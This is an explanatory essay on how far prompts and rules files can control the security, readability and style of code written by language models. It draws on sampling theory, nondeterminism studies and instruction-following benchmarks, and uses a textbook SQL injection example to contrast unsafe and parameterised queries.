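# Can natural-language instructions reliably control the safety and readability of code written by language models?

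## What it would mean for an instruction to control code

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write code from a request in ordinary English. People often ask for the code to be clean, readable or safe, either in a single prompt or in a file that the model receives at the start of every session. Whether these instructions control the code depends a good deal on whether "control" is used in a modest or a strict sense.

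### From a prompt to a program

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software around the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Source code is text, so this loop produces a Python function the same way it produces a letter. The probabilities come from training, first on a huge body of text that includes public code, and then on examples and feedback that make the model more likely to do what a request asks. The public code varies in quality, and models learn insecure practices from it along with secure ones, as *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out.

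Instructions can enter the input at several places. The user prompt is what the person types. The system prompt is text that the maker of a product puts ahead of the conversation. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading and editing files and running commands. It may also read a rules file, which is a text file of standing instructions for agents, kept in the project's repository (the folder that holds its code). One common format is AGENTS.md, which is plain Markdown with no required fields. According to its website, over 60,000 open-source projects use it. The sample file on the site includes style rules such as "Single quotes, no semicolons".

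All of this text reaches the model as tokens, together with the task and whatever files the agent has opened. An instruction works by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow. A code formatter, a conventional program that tidies layout, instead applies its settings each time it runs, so a developer who sets its indentation to two spaces gets two spaces in every file. If the developer writes the same rule in a prompt, the model will probably use two spaces, because training has made such code likely after such an instruction, but no step in the loop checks the finished code against the rule and rejects code that breaks it.

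The makers of coding agents describe their products in similar terms. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads a rules file called CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the agent treats this file as "context, not enforced configuration" and receives it as a user message after the system prompt, with no guarantee of strict compliance. To block a command even if the model issues it, a team has to use permission settings, which the client program enforces, or hooks, which are shell commands that run at fixed points in a session. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) makes the same distinction for the open AGENTS.md format. A developer can use the file to ask an agent to leave another file alone, but can't use it to guarantee that the agent will.

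Giving an instruction higher authority does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users to determine which should take priority when they conflict. However, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the whole Spec as partly a target and acknowledges that training can never cover every possible behaviour.

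The wording of an instruction matters. Anthropic recommends rules concrete enough to verify, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) lists "Write clean code" among the lines that give an agent no information about what a repository requires, and recommends moving any rule that a formatter or an analysis tool can enforce out of prose. "Clean, readable and safe" is also vague, and its terms need definitions before anyone can count how often a model's code meets them.

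### Safe, readable and correct

"Safe" code can mean code with no weakness that an attacker could exploit. A weakness is a kind of coding error, such as letting a stranger's text run as a command. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue hosted by the research organisation MITRE, gives each kind a number. A vulnerability is an exploitable instance of a weakness in a particular program. "Safe" can also mean that the code does no damage when somebody runs it. A clean-up script that deletes the wrong folder does harm without an attacker, and OpenAI is concerned with this sort of damage when it wants its models to minimise irreversible actions. Researchers use "secure" to mean that code resists attack, so that secrets stay secret, data stay intact and the service stays up while someone is trying to break it.

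Readable code is code that a person can understand with little effort, but this definition is hard to apply. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 109 papers and mapped them onto ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that divides software quality into named attributes. The standard lists security and maintainability but not readability, and researchers often use "readability", "maintainability" and "code quality" interchangeably. Security accounted for 33.6% of the studies and readability for 12.9%. Yet practitioners put maintainability and readability first in the team's two workshops, which had fifteen participants, including three of the study's authors.

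Functional correctness is separate from safety and readability. Code is functionally correct if it gives the intended output for its inputs, which researchers usually check by running tests. Correct code can still be unreadable or vulnerable to attack.

### A lookup by email

Suppose someone asks for a "clean, readable and safe" function that finds a user by email address, and the model returns this Python:

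```python
def find_user_by_email(conn, email):
    """Return the user with this email address, or None."""
    query = f"SELECT id, name, email FROM users WHERE email = '{email}'"
    return conn.execute(query).fetchone()
```

It is short, the name fits and a line of documentation explains the result. The trouble lies in the third line, which pastes the caller's text into a command in SQL, the language of databases. Another answer to the same request looks almost identical:

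```python
def find_user_by_email(conn, email):
    """Return the user with this email address, or None."""
    query = "SELECT id, name, email FROM users WHERE email = ?"
    return conn.execute(query, (email,)).fetchone()
```

Here the question mark is a placeholder, and the database receives the command and the address separately. Programmers call this a parameterised query.

An ordinary functional test stores one user, then checks that looking up her address returns her record and that looking up an unknown address returns nothing. Both versions pass. But if an attacker submits `x' OR '1'='1` as the address, the first version builds a query that ends in `WHERE email = 'x' OR '1'='1'`. That condition is true of every row, so the function returns a user's record to someone who knew no address. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue entry for this weakness (SQL injection), shows the same attack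 making a query for one owner's items return everyone's. On databases that accept several commands at once, an attacker can also append a command that deletes the data, so the exploitable flaw can also be destructive.

The parameterised version searches for a user whose address is exactly that odd string, and finds none. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a standard reference on web security, explains that with such queries the database always distinguishes code from data, whatever the user types. OWASP also considers them easier to understand than queries assembled from strings, so in this case the safer code is also more readable. The advice to use parameterised queries is easy to find, and Aasland, Gerlach and Melotti (2022), in *Extract placeholders howto from sqlite3 tutorial*, wrote it into the documentation of Python's own database module.

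Two poorer answers are worth adding. One deletes every apostrophe from the address before pasting it into the query. The other ignores the address and always returns nothing. With SQLite, the small database that ships with Python, the four behave as follows:

| Version | Ordinary address | Address with an apostrophe (o'brien@example.com) | Injection attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query built by string formatting | Works | Crashes | Attack succeeds |
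| Apostrophes deleted, then string formatting | Works | Fails to find the user | Attack fails |
| Always returns nothing | Fails to find the user | Fails to find the user | Attack fails |
| Parameterised query | Works | Works | Attack fails |

A more demanding functional test that included a name with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien, would have caught the first version by luck. The function that returns nothing is secure but useless, so some benchmarks count a solution only if it is both secure and functionally correct, as *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes.

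Experiments show both kinds of half-success. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a task in which a program handles a browser's language preferences and an attacker tries to insert extra header lines. Models given relevant security background wrote code that blocked the attack, but in four samples out of five the code also rejected valid lists of languages. Code that works but is insecure is common enough that *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (2026) coins a name for the misplaced trust it produces. In *SPLASH* (2026), between 24% and 60% of the working programs from the open-weight models failed their security tests.

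*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes a case in which whether the code followed a written requirement varied with the experimental set-up. The model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that reassemble network data from fragments, and each passed the full public test suite. Among attacks with conclusive results, 8 of 9 succeeded against the first program, 8 of 9 against the second and 6 of 7 against the third. None of the programs contained anything about overlapping fragments, although the protocol note already listed the rule for them. Under a different set-up in the same experiment, 0, 2 and 0 of 9 attacks succeeded against three programs from the same model.

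### Ways of measuring

Evidence about generated code comes from several methods. Human raters read the code and score it. Code metrics are formulas over the program's text, such as average line length or the number of branches. Static analysis searches the source code for known bad patterns without running it, and could flag the first email lookup for building SQL out of a variable. Functional tests run the code and check that it does its task. Security tests try a particular attack on the code and check that the attack fails. A proof shows mathematically that, under stated assumptions, the code meets a precise specification on every input.

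Any figure for compliance depends on how the code was checked. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites an example from the team behind the security benchmark SecurityEval, which tested code from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. The team found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples using the static analyser CodeQL, and in 73.84% by manual inspection.

### Three claims

The compliance rate is the share of outputs that have the requested property. For a single task it is a probability:

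P(property | instruction, task, model)

The bar means "given", and the number may change with anything to the right of it: the wording, the task or the model (including its settings and tools). In this notation, the claim that an instruction controls code splits into three claims, ordered from weakest to strongest.

Shift: the instruction raises the compliance rate. P(property | instruction, task, model) is greater than P(property | no instruction, task, model).

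Reliance means that the instruction raises the rate to at least a level r that a person could reasonably depend on, given how serious a failure would be.

Guarantee: with the instruction in place, every output has the property, on every task in scope. The rate is exactly 1.

Suppose a tester samples 100 email lookups without mentioning safety and finds that 60 use parameterised queries, then samples 100 with the instruction and finds that 90 do. That is good evidence for Shift. Whether Reliance holds depends on r, since 90% might be enough for a throwaway script but would be alarming for a login page. Guarantee is false, because even one failure would refute it.

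Even if all 100 outputs comply, that does not guarantee the instruction will always work. A model that fails 3% of the time produces 100 clean outputs in a row about once in twenty attempts (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the test cannot comfortably rule out a 3% failure rate. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean outputs, and the result would apply only to that task, wording and model.

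Small failure rates also add up. If an application contains 100 database queries and each is safe with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them are safe is about 37%, assuming independent failures. Real failures probably cluster, because one model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the application is still at greater risk than any single query, since an attacker needs only one unsafe query.

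The usual measure of coding ability, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests, so it can be high even when many attempts fail. With a success rate of 80% per attempt and five independent attempts, pass@5 is 99.97%, while the chance that all five pass is 33%. Pass@5 is useful to someone who can recognise a good attempt and discard the rest, but someone who will use whatever the model returns should care about the 33% or the 80%.

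High compliance isn't necessarily evidence for Shift either, because the model might have complied without the instruction. Griffiths gave a coding agent two tasks in a real repository, running each five times with a twelve-line AGENTS.md rules file and five times without. No run in either condition touched the protected files, so the result doesn't show whether the file's prohibitions had any effect. The experiment also shows that a single run per condition can mislead. In the first comparison on the harder task, the run with the file was 44% slower, but over five runs per condition the median was 9 to 10% better with the file. Those figures measure speed and cost for one agent in one repository, but a comparison of compliance based on one output per condition would be no more reliable.

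Evidence for Guarantee has to be of another kind, an argument that covers outputs nobody has sampled. Some older methods of program synthesis supply one, because they derive a program together with a proof that it is correct. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review that compares those methods with language models, concludes that the models can offer no formal guarantee for the code they produce. A guarantee can still come from outside the model. If a checker never accepts code that lacks the property, then

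P(property | checker accepts, instruction, task, model) = 1

and this holds for any instruction, including none. A good instruction then means fewer rejected attempts, which can be worth a lot in time and money, but the assurance comes entirely from the checker.

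## Why the same instruction gives different code

If a developer sends the same request to the same model twice, the first answer may use a parameterised query and the second may insert a user's email address directly into the SQL. Most of this variation arises because the software uses random sampling to choose each token. Some variation remains when the developer turns sampling off, and small changes to the request's wording add more.

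### From scores to tokens

At each step a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly probability is spread over the possible next tokens. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, explains how the software then picks a token. The software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains the number.

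The safe and unsafe email lookups first differ at a single character. The unsafe query begins with `f"SELECT`, where the f makes Python insert the values of variables into the string, and the safe one begins with `"SELECT`. Suppose the model chooses only between these two continuations, with a score of 2 for the safe one and 0 for the unsafe one. At a temperature of T = 1, the safe continuation has probability e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. At T = 0.5, dividing the scores by T doubles the gap between them to 4, and the probability rises to 0.98. At T = 2, it falls to 0.73.

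A lower temperature makes a model's output more consistent but not necessarily safer, because it makes the most likely continuation even more likely. If there are two possible continuations, one safe and one unsafe, and the unsafe one has probability 0.88 at T = 1, its probability rises to 0.98 at T = 0.5. Lowering the temperature then cuts the chance of safe code from 12% to 2%.

Two other settings, top-k and top-p, discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities and draws from them. If the safe continuation has probability 0.88, a top-p of 0.85 keeps only that one, which excludes the unsafe one at this step. If the unsafe continuation has probability 0.88 instead, the same setting excludes the safe one. A top-p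 of 0.9 keeps both in either case. Even when these settings exclude the unsafe token, the model can still introduce the weakness later, by starting the query as a plain string and joining the address on with a plus sign.

Once the model writes the f, it is much more likely to paste in the variable, so one sampled token can determine whether the whole function is secure. There are also far too many possible token sequences for anyone to inspect. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token sequences.

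### What an instruction changes

An instruction acts through these scores. In the two-way choice, all that it can do is change the gap between them. If d is the safe score minus the unsafe score, softmax reduces to

p_safe = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

Some values, rounded:

| Gap d | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1 |
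| +2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1 |
| +5 | 0.993 | 0.99995 | 1 |

Suppose that adding "make it secure" raises d by 3. On a task where d was −2, the chance of safe code at T = 1 rises from 12% to 73%, which still leaves more than a quarter of the outputs unsafe. On a task where d was already +2, the same instruction raises the chance from 88% to 99.3%. The measured effect of an instruction depends heavily on what the model would have done without it. At any temperature above zero, and without truncation, no finite value of d makes safe code certain.

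Temperature also affects whether an instruction appears to work. If an instruction raises d from −2 to −0.5, compliance at T = 1 rises from 12% to 38%. Near T = 0, compliance stays close to zero because the unsafe token still has the higher score. Someone who tested only at low temperature would conclude that the instruction was useless, but would see perfect compliance with a slightly stronger instruction that pushed d above zero.

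These scores are invented, and a real function involves hundreds of tokens, some of which an instruction affects more than others. But the sketch explains why the same instruction can help a lot in one place and hardly at all in another.

### At temperature zero

The softmax formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time instead. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no random draw, so identical requests should give identical code.

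In practice they often didn't. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, gave ChatGPT 829 programming problems from three benchmarks, sending the same prompt five times for each. They ran the five programs on the benchmark's tests and counted the problems for which no test produced the same output from all five:

| Benchmark | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
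|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 75.76% | 43.64% |
| APPS | 51.00% | 27.40% |
| HumanEval | 47.56% | 18.29% |

At temperature 1, almost 40% of the HumanEval problems had one program that passed every test and another that passed none. Setting the temperature to 0 greatly reduced the disagreement but did not improve correctness. On CodeContests, the average share of tests passed was 0.16 at temperature 1 and 0.15 at temperature 0. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that have long been superseded, so these percentages don't describe current models. The cause of the disagreement at temperature 0 was still disputed at the time.

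In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave a convincing explanation. Computers store most of the numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In Python, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests affects how the software splits up its sums. One person's output therefore depends slightly on how busy the service is. Many engineers had blamed the chip's parallel cores for finishing in an unpredictable order, but the lab showed that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same answer every time.

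A difference in the last digits can change which token is chosen only when two tokens have almost the same score, but a long answer has many places where this can happen. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. When the lab replaced the low-level routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These answers were prose, but the model uses the same arithmetic to generate code.

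The repair slows the model down. In the lab's trial on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved routines. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since adopted the method, according to *LLM-42* (2026). The paper also describes a case in which one request for deterministic output slowed a whole batch of eleven, cutting throughput by 56%. It suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic serving for debugging and verification.

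Users of commercial services have no such switch for the routines. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with the random seed fixed, which should make the random draws repeat. The outputs still diverged, though rarely and at only a few token positions. The same numerical noise shifts the probabilities, so it may also affect results at temperatures above zero, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out.

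Developers using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 can't lower the temperature, because these models accept only the default sampling settings, according to *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026). In that study, repeated runs with identical settings produced different software. Raising the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, reduced this variation.

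### Small differences in long runs

Small differences can grow more in a coding agent, because one changed token can lead the agent to open a different file, and everything it reads there enters the context for the next step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this with 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. Runs on the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different solution strategies. The same agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Showing that an instruction improves results by two or three points therefore requires several runs.

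The variation is larger for a single task than for an average. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development by agents, included two set-ups that used the same model at temperature 0. They differed only in a simulated user who stepped in after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have had the same results. But 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one set-up and failed in the other. With a second model, GLM-5, the results differed on 104 of 820 tasks. Some of this variation may come from tools and web servers, which a fixed seed cannot control.

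Other recent studies found less variation between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated its full evaluation of web-building agents three times and found a standard deviation of 0.004 in the overall grade of Claude Fable 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 it was about 0.025, while the gaps between model tiers were 0.05 or more. *SWE-NFI* (2026), which covers improvements to qualities of code other than its function, found that most agents' average scores changed little over five runs. It also warns against treating stability as success, because one agent built on GPT-4.1 scored zero in every run.

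I think these results are compatible, since gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others and leave the average almost unchanged. People can rely on the average to choose between two models, but it is little help in judging a single login page they are about to deploy. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) raises the related concern that a security benchmark with one sample per task may misrepresent how a model typically behaves, so it generates three programs per model and task.

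### Changing the words

People often reword requests, and two large studies looked at how wording affects the security of the code when the prompt contains no explicit security instruction.

In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) started from 150 programming requests based on common weaknesses. They used a program that analyses grammar to split each request into phrases and clauses, then made new versions that each left out one of them. This gave 12,960 variants across C, Java and Python. Three open-weight models (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4 and Athene-V2) wrote code for these variants, and the researchers checked it for weaknesses with the static analyser CodeQL.

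Most deletions made little difference. In Python, CodeQL flagged 40.66% of Qwen's programs from the original requests and 45.46% of those from the shortened ones. The figures were 38.00% and 45.16% for Phi-4, and 37.33% and 39.10% for Athene. With only 150 originals per model, chance alone produces errors of about four points, so the gaps could be partly or wholly noise. In C, the analyser flagged about 1% or less whatever the wording, which may reflect the analyser's coverage more than the safety of the programs.

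CodeQL flagged a much higher share of programs when certain phrases were deleted from the request. When the missing phrase was a question word or connective such as "how" or "when", it flagged between 70% and 85% of the Python programs, depending on the model. Those percentages match 19, 21 and 23 out of 27, so the group was probably small. The share also varied with the deletion's position. For Qwen in Python, it was 56.54% when the deletion fell in the second sentence of a request, 70.48% in the third and 84.85% in the fifth. In Java, the risk was concentrated in deletions from the first sentence.

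The position result needs some caution because the team compared each group of variants with the other variants, not with the original requests. Only long requests have a fifth sentence. If those requests happened to describe riskier tasks, their code would have had more weaknesses even without the deletion. Comparing each variant with its own original would separate the two explanations. The team repeated the experiment on a smaller sample with three programs per prompt and saw the same trends, which makes sampling noise a less likely explanation but does not address the possible difference in task risk.

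Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, varied the quality of the whole request. Their benchmark, CWE-BENCH-PYTHON, has 165 tasks, five for each of 33 weaknesses, and each task comes in four versions of similar length. L0 reads like the work of an expert engineer. L1 only sketches some of the edge cases, and L2 leaves out details such as data types, input validation and error handling. L3 gives a novice's high-level wish, often with contradictions in it. Ten models wrote the code, and an automated review compared each program with an expert's list of bad patterns for the weakness in question. Only programs that did their job counted. The average rates of vulnerable code for four of the eight groups of weaknesses were:

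| Group of weaknesses | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control (CWE-284) | 13.59% | 15.00% | 27.81% | 49.84% |
| Handling of exceptional conditions (CWE-703) | 23.12% | 26.88% | 32.66% | 58.59% |
| Protection mechanisms, such as cryptography (CWE-693) | 31.87% | 32.38% | 35.50% | 38.00% |
| Injection and related input flaws (CWE-707) | 31.25% | 32.62% | 27.12% | 30.75% |

For access control, a vague and contradictory request more than tripled the rate of vulnerable code. Ordinary sloppiness, the step from L0 to L1, made very little difference. For injection, however, the clearest requests did no better than the worst. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model under uncertainty takes the simplest route, which for injection tasks is string concatenation, and that a precise description of the function does nothing to discourage this. The mechanism is a guess, but it fits the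 email lookup, where one can describe the function perfectly without mentioning the attack.

The study's design may explain part of the rise in the CWE-703 row. If a clear prompt describes error handling and a vague one omits it, the clear prompt includes nearly the same requirement that the reviewers checked. The L3 versions are also worse than most real requests because they contain deliberate contradictions. I think the table is good evidence that missing information makes code less secure, but weaker evidence of how much a typical developer would gain from better prompts.

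Wang and colleagues also tested paraphrase by rewriting every request in two ways, once with different words and sentence forms and once with the information in a different order, while keeping the meaning and level of clarity the same. At L3, the access-control rates were 49.84% for the original requests and 49.78% and 53.04% for the two rewrites. Changing the temperature for two of the models changed the rates but did not reverse the trend.

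This is compatible with the phrase-deletion study, because deleting "how" and the words attached to it removes information, whereas a careful paraphrase keeps all of it. On average, leaving information out of a request seems to matter more than rewording it. But these are averages over many tasks and several models. A paraphrase can turn safe code into unsafe code, or the reverse, on individual tasks even when the average stays stable.

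### How much a clean record proves

If each function has a 99% chance of following an instruction and failures are independent, all 200 functions in a program follow it with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. If a single misreading instead affects every function, the whole program complies with probability 0.99, and in the other 1% of programs all 200 functions fail to comply.

Nobody is handed the 99%, though. A tester has to estimate it from a sample. If the tester sees no failures in n independent runs, the highest failure rate u that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves

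(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives u ≈ 3/n. Fifty clean runs only show that the failure rate is below about 6%, and 300 clean runs bring the bound down to about 1%. A single failure in fifty runs raises the bound to about 9%. For a 200-function program to comply throughout 95% of the time, again with independent failures, the failure rate per function has to be below about 1 in 3,900. Showing that by sampling would take around 11,700 clean runs.

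The formula also assumes that the tester fixed the wording before the test. Developers usually try several wordings and keep the one that did best. Suppose a developer tries twenty wordings, each with a true failure rate of 6%, and runs each one fifty times. The chance that at least one wording has no failures is about 60%. The developer will probably keep that one and believe it's better than the others, although its true failure rate is the same. A fresh set of runs on the chosen wording would correct the mistake.

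Such a bound no longer applies when the task, the wording or the model changes. If all fifty runs used the same task, they provide almost no evidence about the next one, where the gap between the safe and unsafe scores may be quite different. Repeating one prompt at temperature 0 is especially uninformative about other tasks, because the outputs will be nearly identical. A sample spread over many tasks is better, but it bounds only the average failure rate for tasks of that kind, and the model may still fail half the time on one of them.

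A change of wording can matter just as much. In the CWE-BENCH-PYTHON results, the rate of vulnerable access-control code nearly doubled between L1 and L2, so a bound that a team establishes with carefully written requests doesn't carry over to a colleague's hasty ones. For an agent, the relevant wording includes the files it has opened and the earlier conversation, which differ in almost every session. A new version of the model computes new scores for every token. It may well comply more often than the old one, but the team has to test again to find out.

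## How well models follow instructions that can be checked

A program can check whether code follows some instructions, such as "keep every line under 80 characters", "give every function a docstring" (a short description at the top of the function) and "don't use the os library". These should be the easiest instructions for a language model to follow, because they leave little room for interpretation. Researchers can also count failures across thousands of programs without relying on anyone's taste.

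### How models learn to comply

After training a model on text and examples of good answers, developers usually score answers the model writes and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human raters, another model or, for code, a program.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution*, give the formula for their score, or reward:

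r = f + s + 2fs

Here f is 1 if the code passes its functional tests and 0 if it doesn't, and s is the share of its instructions that the code meets. Working code that meets all seven of its instructions scores 4, and working code that meets six scores about 3.57, or 89% of the maximum. Partial credit is reasonable because a weak model rarely meets all seven and would learn very slowly if only full compliance were rewarded. But it also rewards near misses almost as much as full compliance. Even an all-or-nothing reward only pushes up an average over many tasks, and a model that fails one time in fifty already gets 98% of the maximum.

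After three rounds of the training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, met every instruction on 61% of the tasks in a separate test set, up from 28%. The share of its programs that both worked and met every instruction rose from 15% to 26%.

### What the benchmarks report

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), first released as Vibe Checker, is the most thorough test with program-based checks. It has 30 instructions, each with a pass/fail check, and 27 of the checks are built on Ruff, a Python linter (a tool that searches source code for rule violations). Each of about 2,200 programming tasks came with five of the instructions. Some were practical tasks that used software libraries, and the rest were contest problems. Of the 31 models tested, Claude 4 Opus did best on the library tasks, meeting all five instructions 46.75% of the time. GPT-5 did best on the contest problems, meeting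 all five 40.95% of the time.

These rates probably understate how often models follow ordinary rules. Zhong and colleagues discarded any instruction that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time without writing worse code, so easy instructions are missing. The models tested are also old now.

Huang and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on IFCodeBench, a set of 530 Python problems that they built with their training method and then reviewed by hand. Programs again check compliance, and a language model provides a second check. With one to three instructions, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro met all of them on 96.5% of problems. With seven or more, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, 79.2%. The groups contain different problems, so harder tasks may explain some of the drop. All three models date from late 2025, and their successors may well do better.

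StyleMBPP, from *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025), is smaller in scope but better controlled, because it uses the same 500 simple Python problems with one to six style rules attached. Programs check every rule. When given six rules, GPT-4o followed all of them on 68% of problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro on 13% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1%.

Two other benchmarks use a language model as a judge. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 2,021 tasks in 14 programming languages. Programs check the concrete requirements, such as the type of a parameter, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the abstract ones. When each task had only one requirement, the best of six models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, met it on 63.0% of tasks. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) has 1,000 Python tasks with about seven requirements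 each, and GPT-4o-mini judges everything, including whether the code works. The best of 14 models, o3-mini, met all the requirements on 84.0% of tasks, and on 72.0% the judge also rated the code correct.

| Benchmark | What decides compliance | Instructions per task | Best share that met all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-IF, library tasks | Programs | 5 | 46.8% (Claude 4 Opus) |
| SWE-IF, contest tasks | Programs | 5 | 41.0% (GPT-5) |
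| IFCodeBench | Programs | 7 or more | 79.2% (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5) |
| StyleMBPP | Programs | 6 | 68% (GPT-4o) |
| Duan and colleagues, data-structure tasks | Programs | 4 | 20.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| CIFE | GPT-4o-mini | About 7 | 84.0% (o3-mini) |

The last row deserves less trust than the others because language models used as judges can be lenient. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o write prose under ten instructions. It followed all ten 21% of the time according to programs that checked the output, but 66% of the time according to GPT-4o as a judge. On IFCodeBench the judge and the programs mostly agreed, but for one open model, Seed-OSS-36B, full compliance on the hardest group was 79% according to the judge and 64% according to the programs.

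All these figures are compliance rates measured with the instruction in place, so they are much better evidence about Reliance than about Shift. One SWE-IF instruction requires the model to use OSError, Python's standard name for operating-system errors, instead of any of its older aliases. A program that handles no such errors passes automatically. The seven leading models passed the error-handling checks at least 96% of the time on the library tasks, but some of those passes may have come from programs that handled no such errors.

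### How failures accumulate

If a model follows each of six instructions 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all six 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time. More generally, independence means that the rates multiply:

P(all n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The 74% would rise to at most 95% if failures clustered on the same outputs, and would fall to 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 70% if no output had more than one failure. So 74% is close to the lowest figure that six rates of 95% can produce.

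The published tables make it possible to test the rule. The prediction below raises the average rate per instruction, measured with all the instructions present, to the power of their number:

| Model and tasks | Instructions | Average rate | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus, SWE-IF library tasks | 5 | 85.6% | 46% | 47% |
| GPT-5, SWE-IF library tasks | 5 | 81.8% | 37% | 34% |
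| Claude 4 Opus, SWE-IF contest tasks | 5 | 78.8% | 30% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, StyleMBPP | 6 | 94% | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, Duan and colleagues' data-structure tasks | 4 | 42.4% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, StyleMBPP | 6 | 80% | 26% | 1% |

The rule predicts the results in the first four rows well. But on the data-structure tasks, the model met all four requirements six times as often as predicted, probably because the requirements all concern the same object. A program that picks the wrong data structure is likely to fail the requirements on the structure's size and operations too, so the failures tend to occur in the same programs.

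The last row errs in the other direction, because an average of 80% can hide a rule that the model almost never follows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was its only instruction, but only 2% of the time when it had five others, so the product of the six rates can't exceed 2%. Harada and colleagues' predictions were off by only 0.01 on average when they multiplied the separate rates measured with all six rules present, but by 0.31 when they used rates measured one instruction at a time. Testing each rule separately can therefore lead to a large overestimate of how often a model follows the whole list.

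Models may often break the line limit because another of the six rules requires the file to include the MIT licence notice. In its usual layout, one line of that licence is 78 characters long, and adding "# " to make it a Python comment brings it to 80, one over the limit. A model can follow both rules by breaking the line earlier, but it will exceed the limit if it reproduces the usual layout from memory.

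This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the numbers. If the benchmark draws its combinations of rules evenly, the share of combinations that don't contain both of two particular rules falls like this:

| Number of rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations without the pair | 100% | 93% | 80% | 60% | 33% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all rules met | 96% | 84% | 67% | 48% | 29% | 1% |

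A single bad pair of rules would account for most of the decline. The arithmetic would be the same for any other pair, so it can't prove that the licence is to blame. The model may follow most rules well but consistently fail on one combination, rather than lose track of the list as it grows. A developer can fix that by finding the combination, whereas shortening the list at random might miss it.

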